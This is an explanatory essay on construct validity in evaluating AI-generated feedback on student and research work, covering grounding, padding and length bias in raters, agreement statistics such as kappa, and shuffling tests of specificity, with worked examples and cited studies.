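# Construct validity in evaluations of AI feedback: telling grounded assessment from plausible praise

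## What feedback quality means and what a valid measure of it requires

AI feedback is commentary that an AI system writes about something a person has made, such as an essay, a program, an exam answer or a research paper. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. What the person made is called the work, and the person is called the recipient. Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Feedback*, a report from a workshop of 50 scholars, that educational feedback is meant to support learning by telling learners how their current performance compares with a goal and guiding them in closing the gap.

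Such systems are already common. Yu and Evans, in *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Quality, Relevance and Usability of Generative AI*, cite a RAND survey in which one in four US teachers used AI tools for instruction in the 2023–2024 school year. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), 81% of students used ChatGPT for feedback on their essays.

People usually evaluate AI feedback by having raters score it. A rater is a person who scores feedback written for someone else's work, and an AI judge is a language model that does the same. The score stands in for a construct, which is psychologists' term for a quality that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct.

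### A student argument and three messages

Suppose a student hands in this argument:

> Our school should start at 9:00 instead of 8:00. Teenagers need about nine hours of sleep, and most of my friends get six. When the school in the next town started later, its grades went up. Some parents say a later start would clash with their work, but students' health matters more. A later start would make everyone healthier and happier.

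Three candidate messages come back, each a little over fifty words long.

> Message A: What a wonderful piece of writing! You state your position clearly, support it with thoughtful reasons, and let your passion for the topic shine through. To make it even stronger, consider adding more evidence and developing your ideas in greater depth. You should be very proud of this. Keep up the excellent work!

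> Message B: Your case for a 9:00 start is well organised. The survey of 200 students you cite gives weight to your point about sleep, and you are fair to the parents who worry about work. You could go further by explaining who ran the survey and how, so that readers can trust its numbers.

> Message C: You answer the parents' objection only by saying that health matters more. You could also suggest how families could manage the later hour. Grades at the next town's school may have risen for another reason, so it would help to explain why you think the later start was responsible. "Everyone" in the last sentence is too broad.

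The comments in Message A would fit many other pieces of work equally well. Message B mentions the 9:00 start and the parents, but its only advice is to describe a survey that the student never cited. Message C is accurate and addresses the weakest step in the argument, the inference that the later start caused the better grades.

A rater who is asked only "How good is this feedback?" on a scale from 1 to 5 can reasonably put A first if they care about encouragement. A rater who cares about detail and does not reread the argument can put B first, because its remark about a survey of 200 students seems to come from close reading. C comes first only if the rater checks each message against the work and gives that check the most weight, and the rater was not told to do either. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), which compared human and AI comments in computer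 science courses, suggests that early-stage learners also treat detail as a proxy for actionability, helpfulness and overall quality.

### The properties inside a single score

Grounding sets C apart. The statements and judgements in grounded feedback rest on what is in the work. One part of grounding is faithfulness. A statement is faithful if it agrees with the work, and factual if it agrees with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction but notes that some researchers take the source text as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of faulty AI summaries, gives an example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful to the passage.

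Feedback can misdescribe a pupil's answer even when its science is correct. For example, a pupil writes that the Moon makes its own light, and the comment reads "You correctly explain that the Moon reflects sunlight." A rater who checks only the science will pass this comment.

Checking only for support in the source leads to the opposite error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives the two criteria separate formulas. An answer fails on faithfulness if any of its claims lacks support in the reference text, but it fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is untrue. A claim that the source doesn't address may therefore be true. This matters for feedback because good advice has to go beyond the work. Only statements about the work need support from it, so nobody should mark C down for raising the possibility that grades rose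 for another reason, even though the student never raises it.

Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. Message A does well on it because it contains almost nothing that could conflict with the argument. But A lacks specificity, the degree to which feedback fits this piece of work and not others. Other properties are warranted praise (the amount of praise that the quality of the work and the context justify), coverage of what matters, usable advice and tone.

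| Property | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Few claims, none plainly false | Invents a survey | Accurate |
| Specificity | Fits almost any argument | Fits this one in part | Fits this one |
| Coverage of what matters | Misses the causal jump | Misses the causal jump | Names the causal jump |
| Usable advice | "More evidence", but of what kind? | Impossible to follow | Concrete |
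| Warranted praise | Far too much | Rests partly on the survey | Perhaps too little |
| Tone | Warm | Friendly | Plain |

Researchers often score properties like these separately and then add up the scores. The rubric in *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026) has five dimensions (clarity, accuracy, relevance, engagement and motivation, reflectiveness), with items scored from 0 to 2 and a maximum total of 20. That total implies ten items, one of which is grounding in what the student wrote, so feedback with no grounding could still score 18. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, gave one point each for accurate content, promotion of independent learning, actionability, and a supportive tone. Message A could score three points out of four, because it contains no error of content,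 leaves the thinking to the student, and is supportive.

Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, come closer to grounding. Their system chooses among several AI comments on an essay by averaging three scores: specificity, meaning explicit references to the essay; helpfulness, meaning actionable guidance, with encouragement folded in; and validity, meaning a diagnosis that agrees with the scoring rubric. To make training data for the specificity score, a language model finds the essay passages that each comment quotes. The label combines two proportions, *p*, the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay, and *q*, the share of essay sentences to which the feedback refers:

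specificity = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

One can work this out by hand for the three messages, counting a paraphrase as a reference. All three sentences of C refer to the argument (*p* = 1) and cover three of its five sentences (*q* = 0.6), which gives 0.75. Two of B's three sentences refer to it and also cover three of the five, which gives 0.63. Message A gets zero. The formula handles A very well, but the invented survey lowers B's score no more than a vague sentence would have, because the formula counts references without checking whether the claims about them are true. The validity score would also miss the survey, because it is calculated from the feedback and the rubric's description of the essay's score level, without the essay.

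Reporting each property separately avoids the trade-off. The questionnaire in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) has respondents rate accuracy, relevance, specificity, clarity, actionability and balance individually. It puts tone on a scale from very critical to very positive, so a warmer message does not automatically count as a better one. But it describes specificity as the "level of detail you wanted", which a long generic message might provide. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* instead uses specificity to mean groundedness in the essay. In that study, 99% of cases fell into the top two categories, and the paper warns against treating the measure as one of general quality, actionability or pedagogical value.

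### The same risk in practitioners' terms

Yu and Evans wrote their criteria in 2025 at the Center for Assessment, a US organisation that works on educational testing, to help schools vet feedback tools. They warn that polished AI feedback may rest on "vague phrasing, unsupported claims, or praise that doesn't match the level of performance". Messages A and B together contain all three. Five of the ten criteria concern the feedback itself: accuracy, alignment with standards, clarity, specificity and prioritisation. The other five concern the tool, including whether the vendor can show evidence that the feedback is accurate and helps students learn.

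The criteria came from a synthesis of 33 research reviews, *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* (Yu, 2025). Yu found that reviews called AI feedback "personalized" or "high-quality" but rarely defined either word. Yu also describes feedback that applied nonexistent evaluation criteria or referred to structures that were not in the student's work. Older frameworks for judging feedback are little help with these errors because they were designed for feedback from teachers, which was assumed to be accurate.

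The list has two weaknesses as a measuring instrument. Its accuracy question combines whether the feedback is factually correct with whether it matches what the student did, so it can't give a clear verdict on the comment about the Moon, which is factually correct but doesn't match the student's work. None of the ten criteria includes a question about praise, even though the introduction identifies mismatched praise as a danger.

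### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI, in tests of anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that investigators must study construct validity whenever they accept no criterion as entirely adequate for the quality they want to measure. One of their examples is a test of "compulsive rigidity" with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates a rather easy-going patient as rigid after the patient leans over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating is a fallible indicator, like the test, and has no special authority over it. The same is largely true of an expert's overall mark for a feedback message. When an AI judge disagrees with the expert, either may be wrong, or the idea of quality may be too loose.

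Cronbach and Meehl replace the perfect criterion with what they call a nomological network, a set of laws that tie the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A small network for grounding might predict that readers can find whatever the feedback mentions in the student's work, and that the feedback makes less sense when attached to another student's work. Predictions that keep failing count against the score or the theory behind it. Studies can give a test a degree of support, but Cronbach and Meehl reject the idea that a study could end by declaring it valid.

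In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which builds on his 1989 chapter, Messick treats validity as a property of what scores mean and the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. His principles also apply to ratings and to the quality of products, so they cover scores for feedback. The same scores can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. For example, ratings of friendliness may support the claim that students will like a tool without giving a school any reason to trust its diagnosis of their essays.

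Messick describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of the construct, as when a feedback rubric covers clarity and tone but omits accuracy. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores, as when message C gains a point after someone pads it with courtesies. The name at the top of a message can also affect scores. Meyer and colleagues report that students' judgements of feedback quality may depend more on the provider's credibility than on the feedback itself.

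Cronbach and Meehl show how to roughly estimate such contamination. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, if feedback scores correlated 0.60 with word count, at least 36% of their reliable variance would be irrelevant, provided that length has nothing to do with quality. That is a strong assumption, because a message that makes more good points will usually be longer.

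Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick calls this judgement "tricky and contentious". In feedback, tone is the hard case. Meyer and colleagues find the evidence on praise mixed: it can raise motivation when it recognises effort, strategy or progress, but it can reduce engagement when it implies that the student has already reached the goal. There is good reason to include tone when measuring how feedback affects motivation, but a score for whether feedback is right about the work should exclude it. Tone can be rated separately if needed.

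*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) turned these ideas into a procedure. Kane complained that validators heard a great deal about how to collect evidence but very little about which evidence to collect. He proposed that they first write down the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from the score to a conclusion or decision. They then evaluate it with a second argument, called the validity argument.

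The claim "System X scored 4.2 and system Y 3.8, so the school should use X" depends on four assumptions: (1) raters compared the feedback with the work, (2) other raters and essays would give a similar gap, (3) the gap reflects better feedback rather than a warmer style, and (4) feedback that is better in this sense helps students. Kane would focus validation on whichever assumption looks most doubtful. For fluent AI text, that is probably the first or the third, and more ratings from the same people would test neither.

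### Agreement between measures and between raters

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes the pattern of correlations a valid measure should show. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. For example, raters give higher grounding scores to messages in which a second person can trace more comments to particular lines of the work. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement between measures of different constructs, as when grounding scores do not closely follow friendliness scores.

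Ratings often fail the discriminant half. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Sharing a method produced a much higher correlation than sharing a trait. In the related halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences every separate rating. A rater who likes message A's first line might well rate it higher for specificity too. Splitting one question into six therefore does not guarantee six separate measurements.

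Tests of AI systems have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard test sets with a scoring rule. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

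Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, with agreement between two very similar methods at the reliability end and agreement between two very different methods at the validity end. Two raters with the same training and the same one-question form are very similar methods. If both reward warmth, they will agree closely that A is the best message, and their scores will be reliable even though they are wrong.

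The usual statistic for agreement between two raters who sort items into categories is kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains as the proportion of agreement that remains after one removes chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 messages into grounded and ungrounded, each calls 90 of them grounded, and they agree on 90. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 82% of the messages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, so 90% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. Kappa also depends heavily on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions,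 and under the simplest, in which each rater tosses a fair coin, chance agreement is 50% and the same data give a kappa of 0.80. A kappa value means little unless the study also reports which definition it used and how common each category was.

### What a valid score must do

Correlations can leave the cause in dispute, so Cronbach and Meehl also recommend changing something and checking whether the score responds as the theory predicts. For example, scores on a good test of intellectual functioning should rise after coaching that improves a pupil's intellectual functioning in school, but not after coaching that improves only test-taking. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on feedback, with the advantage that they can rewrite a message at will.

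A valid score must fall when feedback loses its grounding but is otherwise unchanged. One test is to replace "the next town's school" in message C with "the three pilot schools", which the student never mentioned. The sentence keeps its length, tone and apparent precision, but it is now false about the student's work. Another test is to attach C, unchanged, to another student's argument about school uniforms. A score that stays the same after either change does not measure grounding, however closely the raters agree.

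The score must also stay the same when only length or tone changes. Adding "Thank you for sharing this, and please take your time with the comments below" to message C makes it longer and kinder but gives no new information about the argument. The rewriting should not add another accurate point about the argument, since that would improve coverage and justify a higher score. It should also not add praise such as "This is wonderful", which judges the work and can be undeserved.

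Neither requirement is enough alone. A rater who gives every message a 3 never responds to length or tone, and a rater who marks down any altered message will seem to detect lost grounding. Small changes in score are also expected, since the same rater may score the same message differently on two days. Adding the false detail should therefore lower the score by much more than adding the courtesies changes it.

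## Why evaluators give padded and fluent feedback higher scores

Expert raters give higher scores to feedback padded with empty words. The best evidence comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers give feedback on papers that others have submitted for publication. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, to score reviews of submitted papers.

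### The padding trial at NeurIPS

The study, published in PLOS ONE, included a randomised trial of review length. The team chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand, taking care not to improve it. To add length, they opened text boxes with a sentence that repeated the heading, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the multiple-choice ratings as prose, and copied in the paper's abstract. The mean length rose from 268 words to 755. Goldberg and colleagues printed two of the pairs in a 2023 preprint. In one pair, the opening of an objection grew from "Training efficiency" to "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency."

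After the same treatment, Message C, the accurate one about the 9:00 start, would open by telling the student only things they already know: "I will first summarise your argument and then turn to its weaknesses. You argue that school should start at 9:00 instead of 8:00, and you mention sleep, grades and parents."

The 458 raters had served at the conference as reviewers or meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. None had handled the paper they were given, so none had seen the original review. Each received the paper and one randomly chosen version of the review and did not know that the experiment was about length. On average, 23 people scored each version.

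On a scale from 1 to 7, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Padding raised scores by 0.58 points among reviewers and 0.39 among meta-reviewers, but the sample of 124 meta-reviewers is too small to show that senior people resist padding better.

Goldberg and colleagues also report a Mann-Whitney effect of 0.64. They paired every score for a padded review with every score for the original of the same review, and the padded version scored higher in 64% of the pairs, with each tie counted as half. If padding made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

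The raters also scored four separate criteria on five-point scales:

| Question | Rise in mean score after padding | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7 points) | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 60% |
| Evaluations are well supported | 0.31 | 59% |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

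The trial used only ten reviews. It nearly tripled their length, so it doesn't show how adding a tenth more text would affect scores. The raters were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and their scores had no consequences for anyone. Raters might take more care when a prize or a purchase depends on their scores.

### Why separate criteria did not remove the bias

Padding raised scores in this trial even though the questions were fairly precise, which might have kept raters from relying on a vague impression of thoroughness. The form gave "a generic review that is applicable to any paper" as an example of the lowest overall score, and it described a well-supported review as one whose objective arguments are correct and "grounded in the paper's content". Padding gave no argument any new support, but the scores for support still rose by 0.31.

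The rise in coverage is easier to excuse, because evaluators were asked whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and the padding wrote out ratings of such things in prose. The copied abstract may also have looked like close engagement with the paper. Such copying would also raise the specificity score of Chu and colleagues, a formula that counts references to the work, even when they merely repeat its content.

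The other increases look like the halo effect, which *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known weaknesses of scoring with rubrics. A halo is hard to prove from ordinary ratings, because a careful reviewer may really be better on every criterion. The trial avoids this difficulty because padding improved nothing, yet ratings rose on all four criteria. But a halo alone would probably have raised them by similar amounts. The larger rise for coverage suggests that padding raised that rating directly, which then raised the others.

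Authors showed a clearer halo effect when they scored reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of scores, each pair given by one author to two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter, and the two reviews' average scores from non-authors were within a point of each other. Authors scored the rejecting review 1.4 points lower on the seven-point scale, and the accepting review had an 82% chance of getting the higher score.

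Scores on all four criteria also fell, by between 0.97 and 1.28 points on five-point scales, with the largest fall for "well supported". Nobody randomised the recommendations, so the reviews in a matched pair could still differ somewhat in quality. But people with no stake in the paper showed no strong tendency to prefer favourable reviews, so differences in quality probably don't explain most of the gap.

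### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

Outside the trial, Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 scores for 9,870 reviews from authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers. Excluding ties, two people who scored the same pair of reviews ranked them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the question. Random scores would produce 50%. Reviewers of papers at the same conference in 2016 disagreed 25% to 30% of the time, so people seem to find it about as hard to agree on reviews as on papers.

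People also combined the criteria differently. The team fitted the best common rule for predicting the overall score from the four criteria, but the actual overall scores still differed from its predictions by about 0.45 points on average.

An obvious response is to train raters until they agree. That would reduce some of the noise, but it could leave a preference for length untouched. To estimate how much raters differ in leniency, Goldberg and colleagues modelled each score as a sum:

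score = quality of the review + leniency of the rater + noise

A harsh rater affects the second term. If every rater likes long reviews, however, a long review gains the same amount whoever scores it, and the model counts that gain as quality. One has to split the first term to see it. Leaving leniency aside, the score becomes:

score = grounding + length bonus + tone bonus + noise

Suppose someone adds 100 words of padding and a friendlier ending to message B, the one with the invented survey. On a seven-point scale, suppose grounding earns message C 4 points and message B 3, and B gains 1 point for length and 0.5 for tone. B then averages 4.5 and C averages 4.0, so the worse feedback gets the higher score.

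Noise sometimes corrects this result. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.92 points. If it follows a normal distribution and one rater scores both messages, C comes out ahead about 35% of the time. Averaging scores from more raters makes the wrong result more likely. With 25 raters, C comes out ahead only about 3% of the time.

A shared bias can even increase agreement. Suppose that raters' scores depend only on grounding and random noise, which vary equally. Two raters' scores then correlate 0.50. If both raters also reward length, which varies as much as grounding and is unrelated to it, their scores correlate 0.67, but the correlation between each rater's scores and grounding falls from 0.71 to 0.58. The ratings have improved by the usual test of agreement, even though they now measure grounding less well.

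### Fluency and tone

The evidence on fluency is less direct. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a trial, in which papers at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, were initially assigned at random to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the area chairs who oversaw the reviewing scored them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved the gap to 0.04.

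They also assigned some reviewers to the two groups at random and compared reviews of the same paper from both. The permissive group still wrote slightly more, but the gap in quality scores vanished (−0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.10). Polishing therefore seems to have done little to raise reviewers' scores. But the test was weak because the two groups behaved too much alike. A program that detects AI text classified only 48% of sampled reviews from the banned group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group.

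Judgements can become more fluent without becoming more accurate. *Diptych* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people compare pieces of music. After using it, people often wrote longer judgements with more technical terms, such as stereo width and compression, but expert support for those judgements did not rise to match. The paper warns that polished wording makes it harder to notice when a judgement is poorly supported. Raters of AI feedback face the same difficulty with every message, because even a careless comment from a language model is usually well written.

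Most of the evidence on tone comes from people who received the feedback. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which students found feedback with praise, encouragement and emojis more helpful than neutral feedback, and felt less angry and demotivated. The same students may have been less likely to finish reading the longer messages. The NeurIPS results on favourable reviews suggest that independent raters may care less about warmth, so the tone bonus of 0.5 in the worked example could be too large for them and too small for students.

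These biases matter most when they favor the same reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that all the models it tested wrote substantially longer reviews than people did. The models also gave higher scores. For papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, the mean score was 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from one model and 7.9 from each of the other two. When authors compare such reviews with human ones, the AI reviews have two advantages unrelated to grounding, their length and their higher scores. Goldberg and colleagues gave this warning about a 2023 study in which authors found GPT-4's reviews more helpful than some human reviews.

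### Ranking feedback and tagging its faults

An overall ranking can also hide errors that a closer check would find. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Balse and colleagues that showed this with explanations of logical errors in student programs. GPT-3.5-turbo and five undergraduate teaching assistants explained what was wrong with 30 faulty solutions to six Python problems from an introductory exam. Assistants then ranked the explanations without knowing who had written each one. The model's average rank was 2.48, almost level with the best assistant's 2.45.

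Two experienced instructors also tagged faults in the model's 30 explanations. They found that 28 identified at least one real error in the program, which may be why the explanations ranked so well. But 15 contained at least one incorrect statement, 10 missed at least one error, and only 10 were completely correct.

The model is long out of date, so these error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The results also don't prove that the assistants ranked badly. The human explanations may have contained mistakes too, and the instructors who tagged the explanations had more experience than the assistants who ranked them. But ranks are relative for any model, so an explanation can come first because it is sound or because the others are worse. A high rank doesn't help a student if the explanation contains an incorrect statement.

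Tagging also reduces the effect of padding on scores, because a rater who has to point to a fault must read a particular sentence and compare it with the work. "I will first summarise your argument" contains nothing to tag, so it doesn't change the score. However, a raw count of faults is biased against longer feedback, which contains more sentences that could be wrong.

Detailed rubrics do not always help evaluators distinguish better work from worse. Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each document on a detailed rubric, and for others they chose the better of two. They favoured the higher-quality document 67% of the time when choosing between pairs, against 54% when using rubrics, and choosing took less than half as long. On about three-quarters of the individual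 rubric criteria, they gave documents of different quality the same number of points.

But length explains much of that success. The better documents were usually longer, so the team rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 new judgements. They estimate that about 66% of the better documents' original advantage over chance was associated with length. Their model assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. If so, it follows that the lawyers chose the weaker document slightly more often than the better one when the weaker one was longer. Yang and colleagues caution that the effect of length may not be pure bias, because thorough legal work often takes more words.

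### Whether longer feedback is better

Longer feedback can be better feedback, because a reviewer who finds six problems has to write more than one who finds a single problem. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers sent medical reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors' ratings of the reviews correlated somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewers reported, so overall ratings partly reflect real quality.

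Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, make a stronger case for length. They linked reviews of 58,093 publications to later citations, and in eight of nine statistical models, papers with longer reviews received more citations. They found no such relationship for reviews under 200 words, but conclude that detailed reviews improve papers. The models controlled for the journal's impact factor, funding, field and several other factors, but the correlation could still arise because reviewers write more about papers that interest them. The reviews also came from a website where reviewers chose to record their work, and Maddi and Miotti acknowledge that people may have recorded mainly their best ones.

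*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a live web programming course. After longer AI messages, students were less likely to submit a correct program next, needed more further attempts, and took longer to resubmit. Programs with more wrong with them probably get longer messages, so this doesn't prove that length does harm either. The statistical models adjusted for differences between students and between exercises, but one student's submissions for the same exercise can still vary in how much is wrong with them.

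People often want more detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked AI for longer or more detailed responses at least once, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who more often asked for shorter responses also gave length less weight when judging other responses. For people who make these requests, length is partly a preference, and a study of satisfaction could fairly count it.

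These findings are compatible with the padding trial, because longer reviews can be better on average even if padding raises scores without improving quality. When a person writes a review, length is at least a sign of effort, because writing takes time. A language model can produce 700 words as easily as 200, so length is a much weaker sign in AI feedback. AI judges also tend to prefer longer feedback, so replacing human raters with them would not solve the problem.

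### Controls for length

Any comparison of AI and human feedback should therefore control for length. In a small physics study by Wan and Chen (2024), as Chen and colleagues describe it, four student researchers compared 16 pairs of human and AI comments. They rated the two kinds equally correct but found the AI comments more helpful. The human comments tended to be shorter, so the ratings don't show whether the AI comments were actually more helpful or just longer.

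One option is to compare only messages of similar length. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) did this to check a different claim, that AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for reviews that people wrote with or without AI help. The paper limited both groups to reviews of 261 to 672 words and found that the AI reviews were still slightly more alike, so length did not explain the difference. However, matching by length can leave an unusual sample, made up of the shortest AI reviews and the longest human ones.

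Statistical adjustment for length keeps all the data. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), AI reviews scored 0.65 points higher than human reviews on a measure of quality, but adjusting for length shrank the gap by about 74%, to roughly 0.17. Some of that reduction may reflect real quality rather than bias, since the AI reviews could have been longer because they contained more good points. Matching has the same weakness. Either method can show that an advantage remains at equal length, but if the advantage disappears, neither can show that it was undeserved.

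A padded control can separate the effect of length from the effect of content. The researcher pads the human feedback to the length of the AI feedback without adding content, as Goldberg and colleagues did with their ten reviews. If the padded version then scores as high as the AI feedback, length alone is enough to explain the original gap. If the AI feedback still scores higher, it has some other advantage, such as better points or smoother prose, but the researcher can't tell which from the scores.

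In the NeurIPS trial, adding 487 words raised scores by 0.56 points. If the effect were proportional to the number of words added, the 83 extra words in the average AI review at ICLR would raise scores by about a tenth of a point. The same paper also tested an AI agent whose reviews averaged 1,341 words, and its 917 extra words would raise scores by about a full point. These estimates are rough because proportionality is only a guess, and raters may well tire of padding before it reaches that length.

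Researchers can also use padding to measure the length bonus and the value of grounding on the same scale. A researcher could give raters messages B and C, each with and without 100 words of padding, then measure how much the padding raises a message's score and how much inventing a survey lowers B's. Dividing B's loss by the gain per word of padding gives the number of empty words needed to make up for the invention, which was 100 in the worked example.

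## Testing whether feedback is specific by pairing it with other work

The shuffling test measures how specific a piece of feedback is. A researcher scores how well the feedback fits the work it was written about, then pairs it with a different work and scores the fit again. Specific feedback should lose most of its score.

### The shuffling test on research papers

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, ran the test on GPT-4, a leading model at the time. GPT-4 commented on 3,096 papers from 15 journals in the Nature family and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, all of which people had already reviewed. The test then had four steps:

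1. GPT-4 turned its own feedback and each human review into lists of separate points. The team kept only criticisms.
2. GPT-4 looked for points that the two lists had in common and rated how similar they were. The team accepted only pairs rated 7 or more out of 10, because GPT-4 was too generous with matches below that.
3. The team calculated the overlap, which is the share of GPT-4's points that matched a point from one human reviewer.
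4. They paired each human review with GPT-4's feedback on a different paper and calculated the overlap again. The other paper came from the same journal and broad subject category or, for ICLR, from the same year's conference.

If GPT-4 wrote much the same feedback on every paper, shuffling would barely change the overlap. One can express the change as a relative drop:

relative drop = 1 − (shuffled overlap / matched overlap)

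A value of 0 means the feedback fits other papers just as well as its own, and a value of 1 means shuffling removes all the overlap.

| Papers | Matched overlap | Shuffled overlap | Relative drop | Overlap between two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature family | 30.85% | 0.43% | 0.99 | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 0.90 | 35.25% |

GPT-4's feedback clearly depended on the paper. More overlap remained at ICLR, probably because reviewers in a single field repeatedly ask for the same things. GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as people did, and that request can match a review of almost any machine learning paper. Matching errors may also contribute, since co-authors who checked the matching by hand rejected about 22% of GPT-4's proposed matches.

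A review can have a high relative drop even if most of its comments are generic. Suppose a review makes ten points. Three match a human reviewer's points and would fit no other paper, while the other seven are remarks like "clarify the writing" that no reviewer made about either paper. The overlap falls from 30% to zero, so the relative drop is 1, the maximum. Points that match no human reviewer's don't affect the relative drop, and 42% of GPT-4's points on the Nature-family papers were of this kind. Praise has no effect either, because the team removed it in the first step.

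Differences in topic also make this version of the test easy to pass. Advice to test a battery at more temperatures won't match anything in a review of a paper on black holes, but it might suit hundreds of papers on batteries. This may be why some researchers still found the feedback vague. Liang and colleagues surveyed 308 people who had received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. About 31% found the comments at least as specific as peer reviewers', and another 33% found them less specific than many reviewers' comments but more specific than some. One participant called the potential reasons "too vague and not domain specific".

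*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that human reviewers had also raised 74% of the points that newer AI reviewers made about Nature-family papers, compared with 58% for GPT-4 in the 2023 study. The two studies matched points differently, so the comparison is rough. Neither percentage measures specificity without a shuffled baseline, because human reviewers also make generic points, which an AI system can match without reading the paper closely.

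The same method could work for student writing. *SEFORA* (2026) provides a public collection of college essays with instructors' comments, and a procedure that splits AI feedback into units and matches them with the instructor's comments. A researcher would only have to add the step of pairing the feedback with a different essay.

### Swaps within one assignment

A stricter test swaps feedback between answers to the same question, so the topic alone can't show which answer the feedback was written for. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this with 442 handwritten answers to one trigonometry question from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small and fast Google model, first wrote a paragraph of feedback on each answer. The same model then received an image of one answer with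 several feedback paragraphs and ranked the paragraphs by how well they suited the answer. One paragraph had been written for that answer, and the rest were drawn at random from feedback on other students' answers.

With two paragraphs to choose from, the judge ranked the right one first for 95.9% of answers, against 50% by chance. With five, it did so for 89.6%, against 20% by chance. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, these results are 0.92 and 0.87. In 38 of the 46 errors with five paragraphs, the judge ranked the right one second. It mainly confused answers that were almost identical and almost complete, for which similar feedback is reasonable.

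This design needs no human reviews, because the judge compares the feedback directly with the work. It also covers praise and points that no reviewer would have raised. But random alternatives may differ from the right paragraph in obvious ways, since one student may have solved the whole problem and another hardly started. Also, feedback that only lists which of five yes-or-no rubric criteria a student met can take 32 forms, so a judge could often match it without further detail. Drawing the alternatives from students who met the same criteria would make the test harder.

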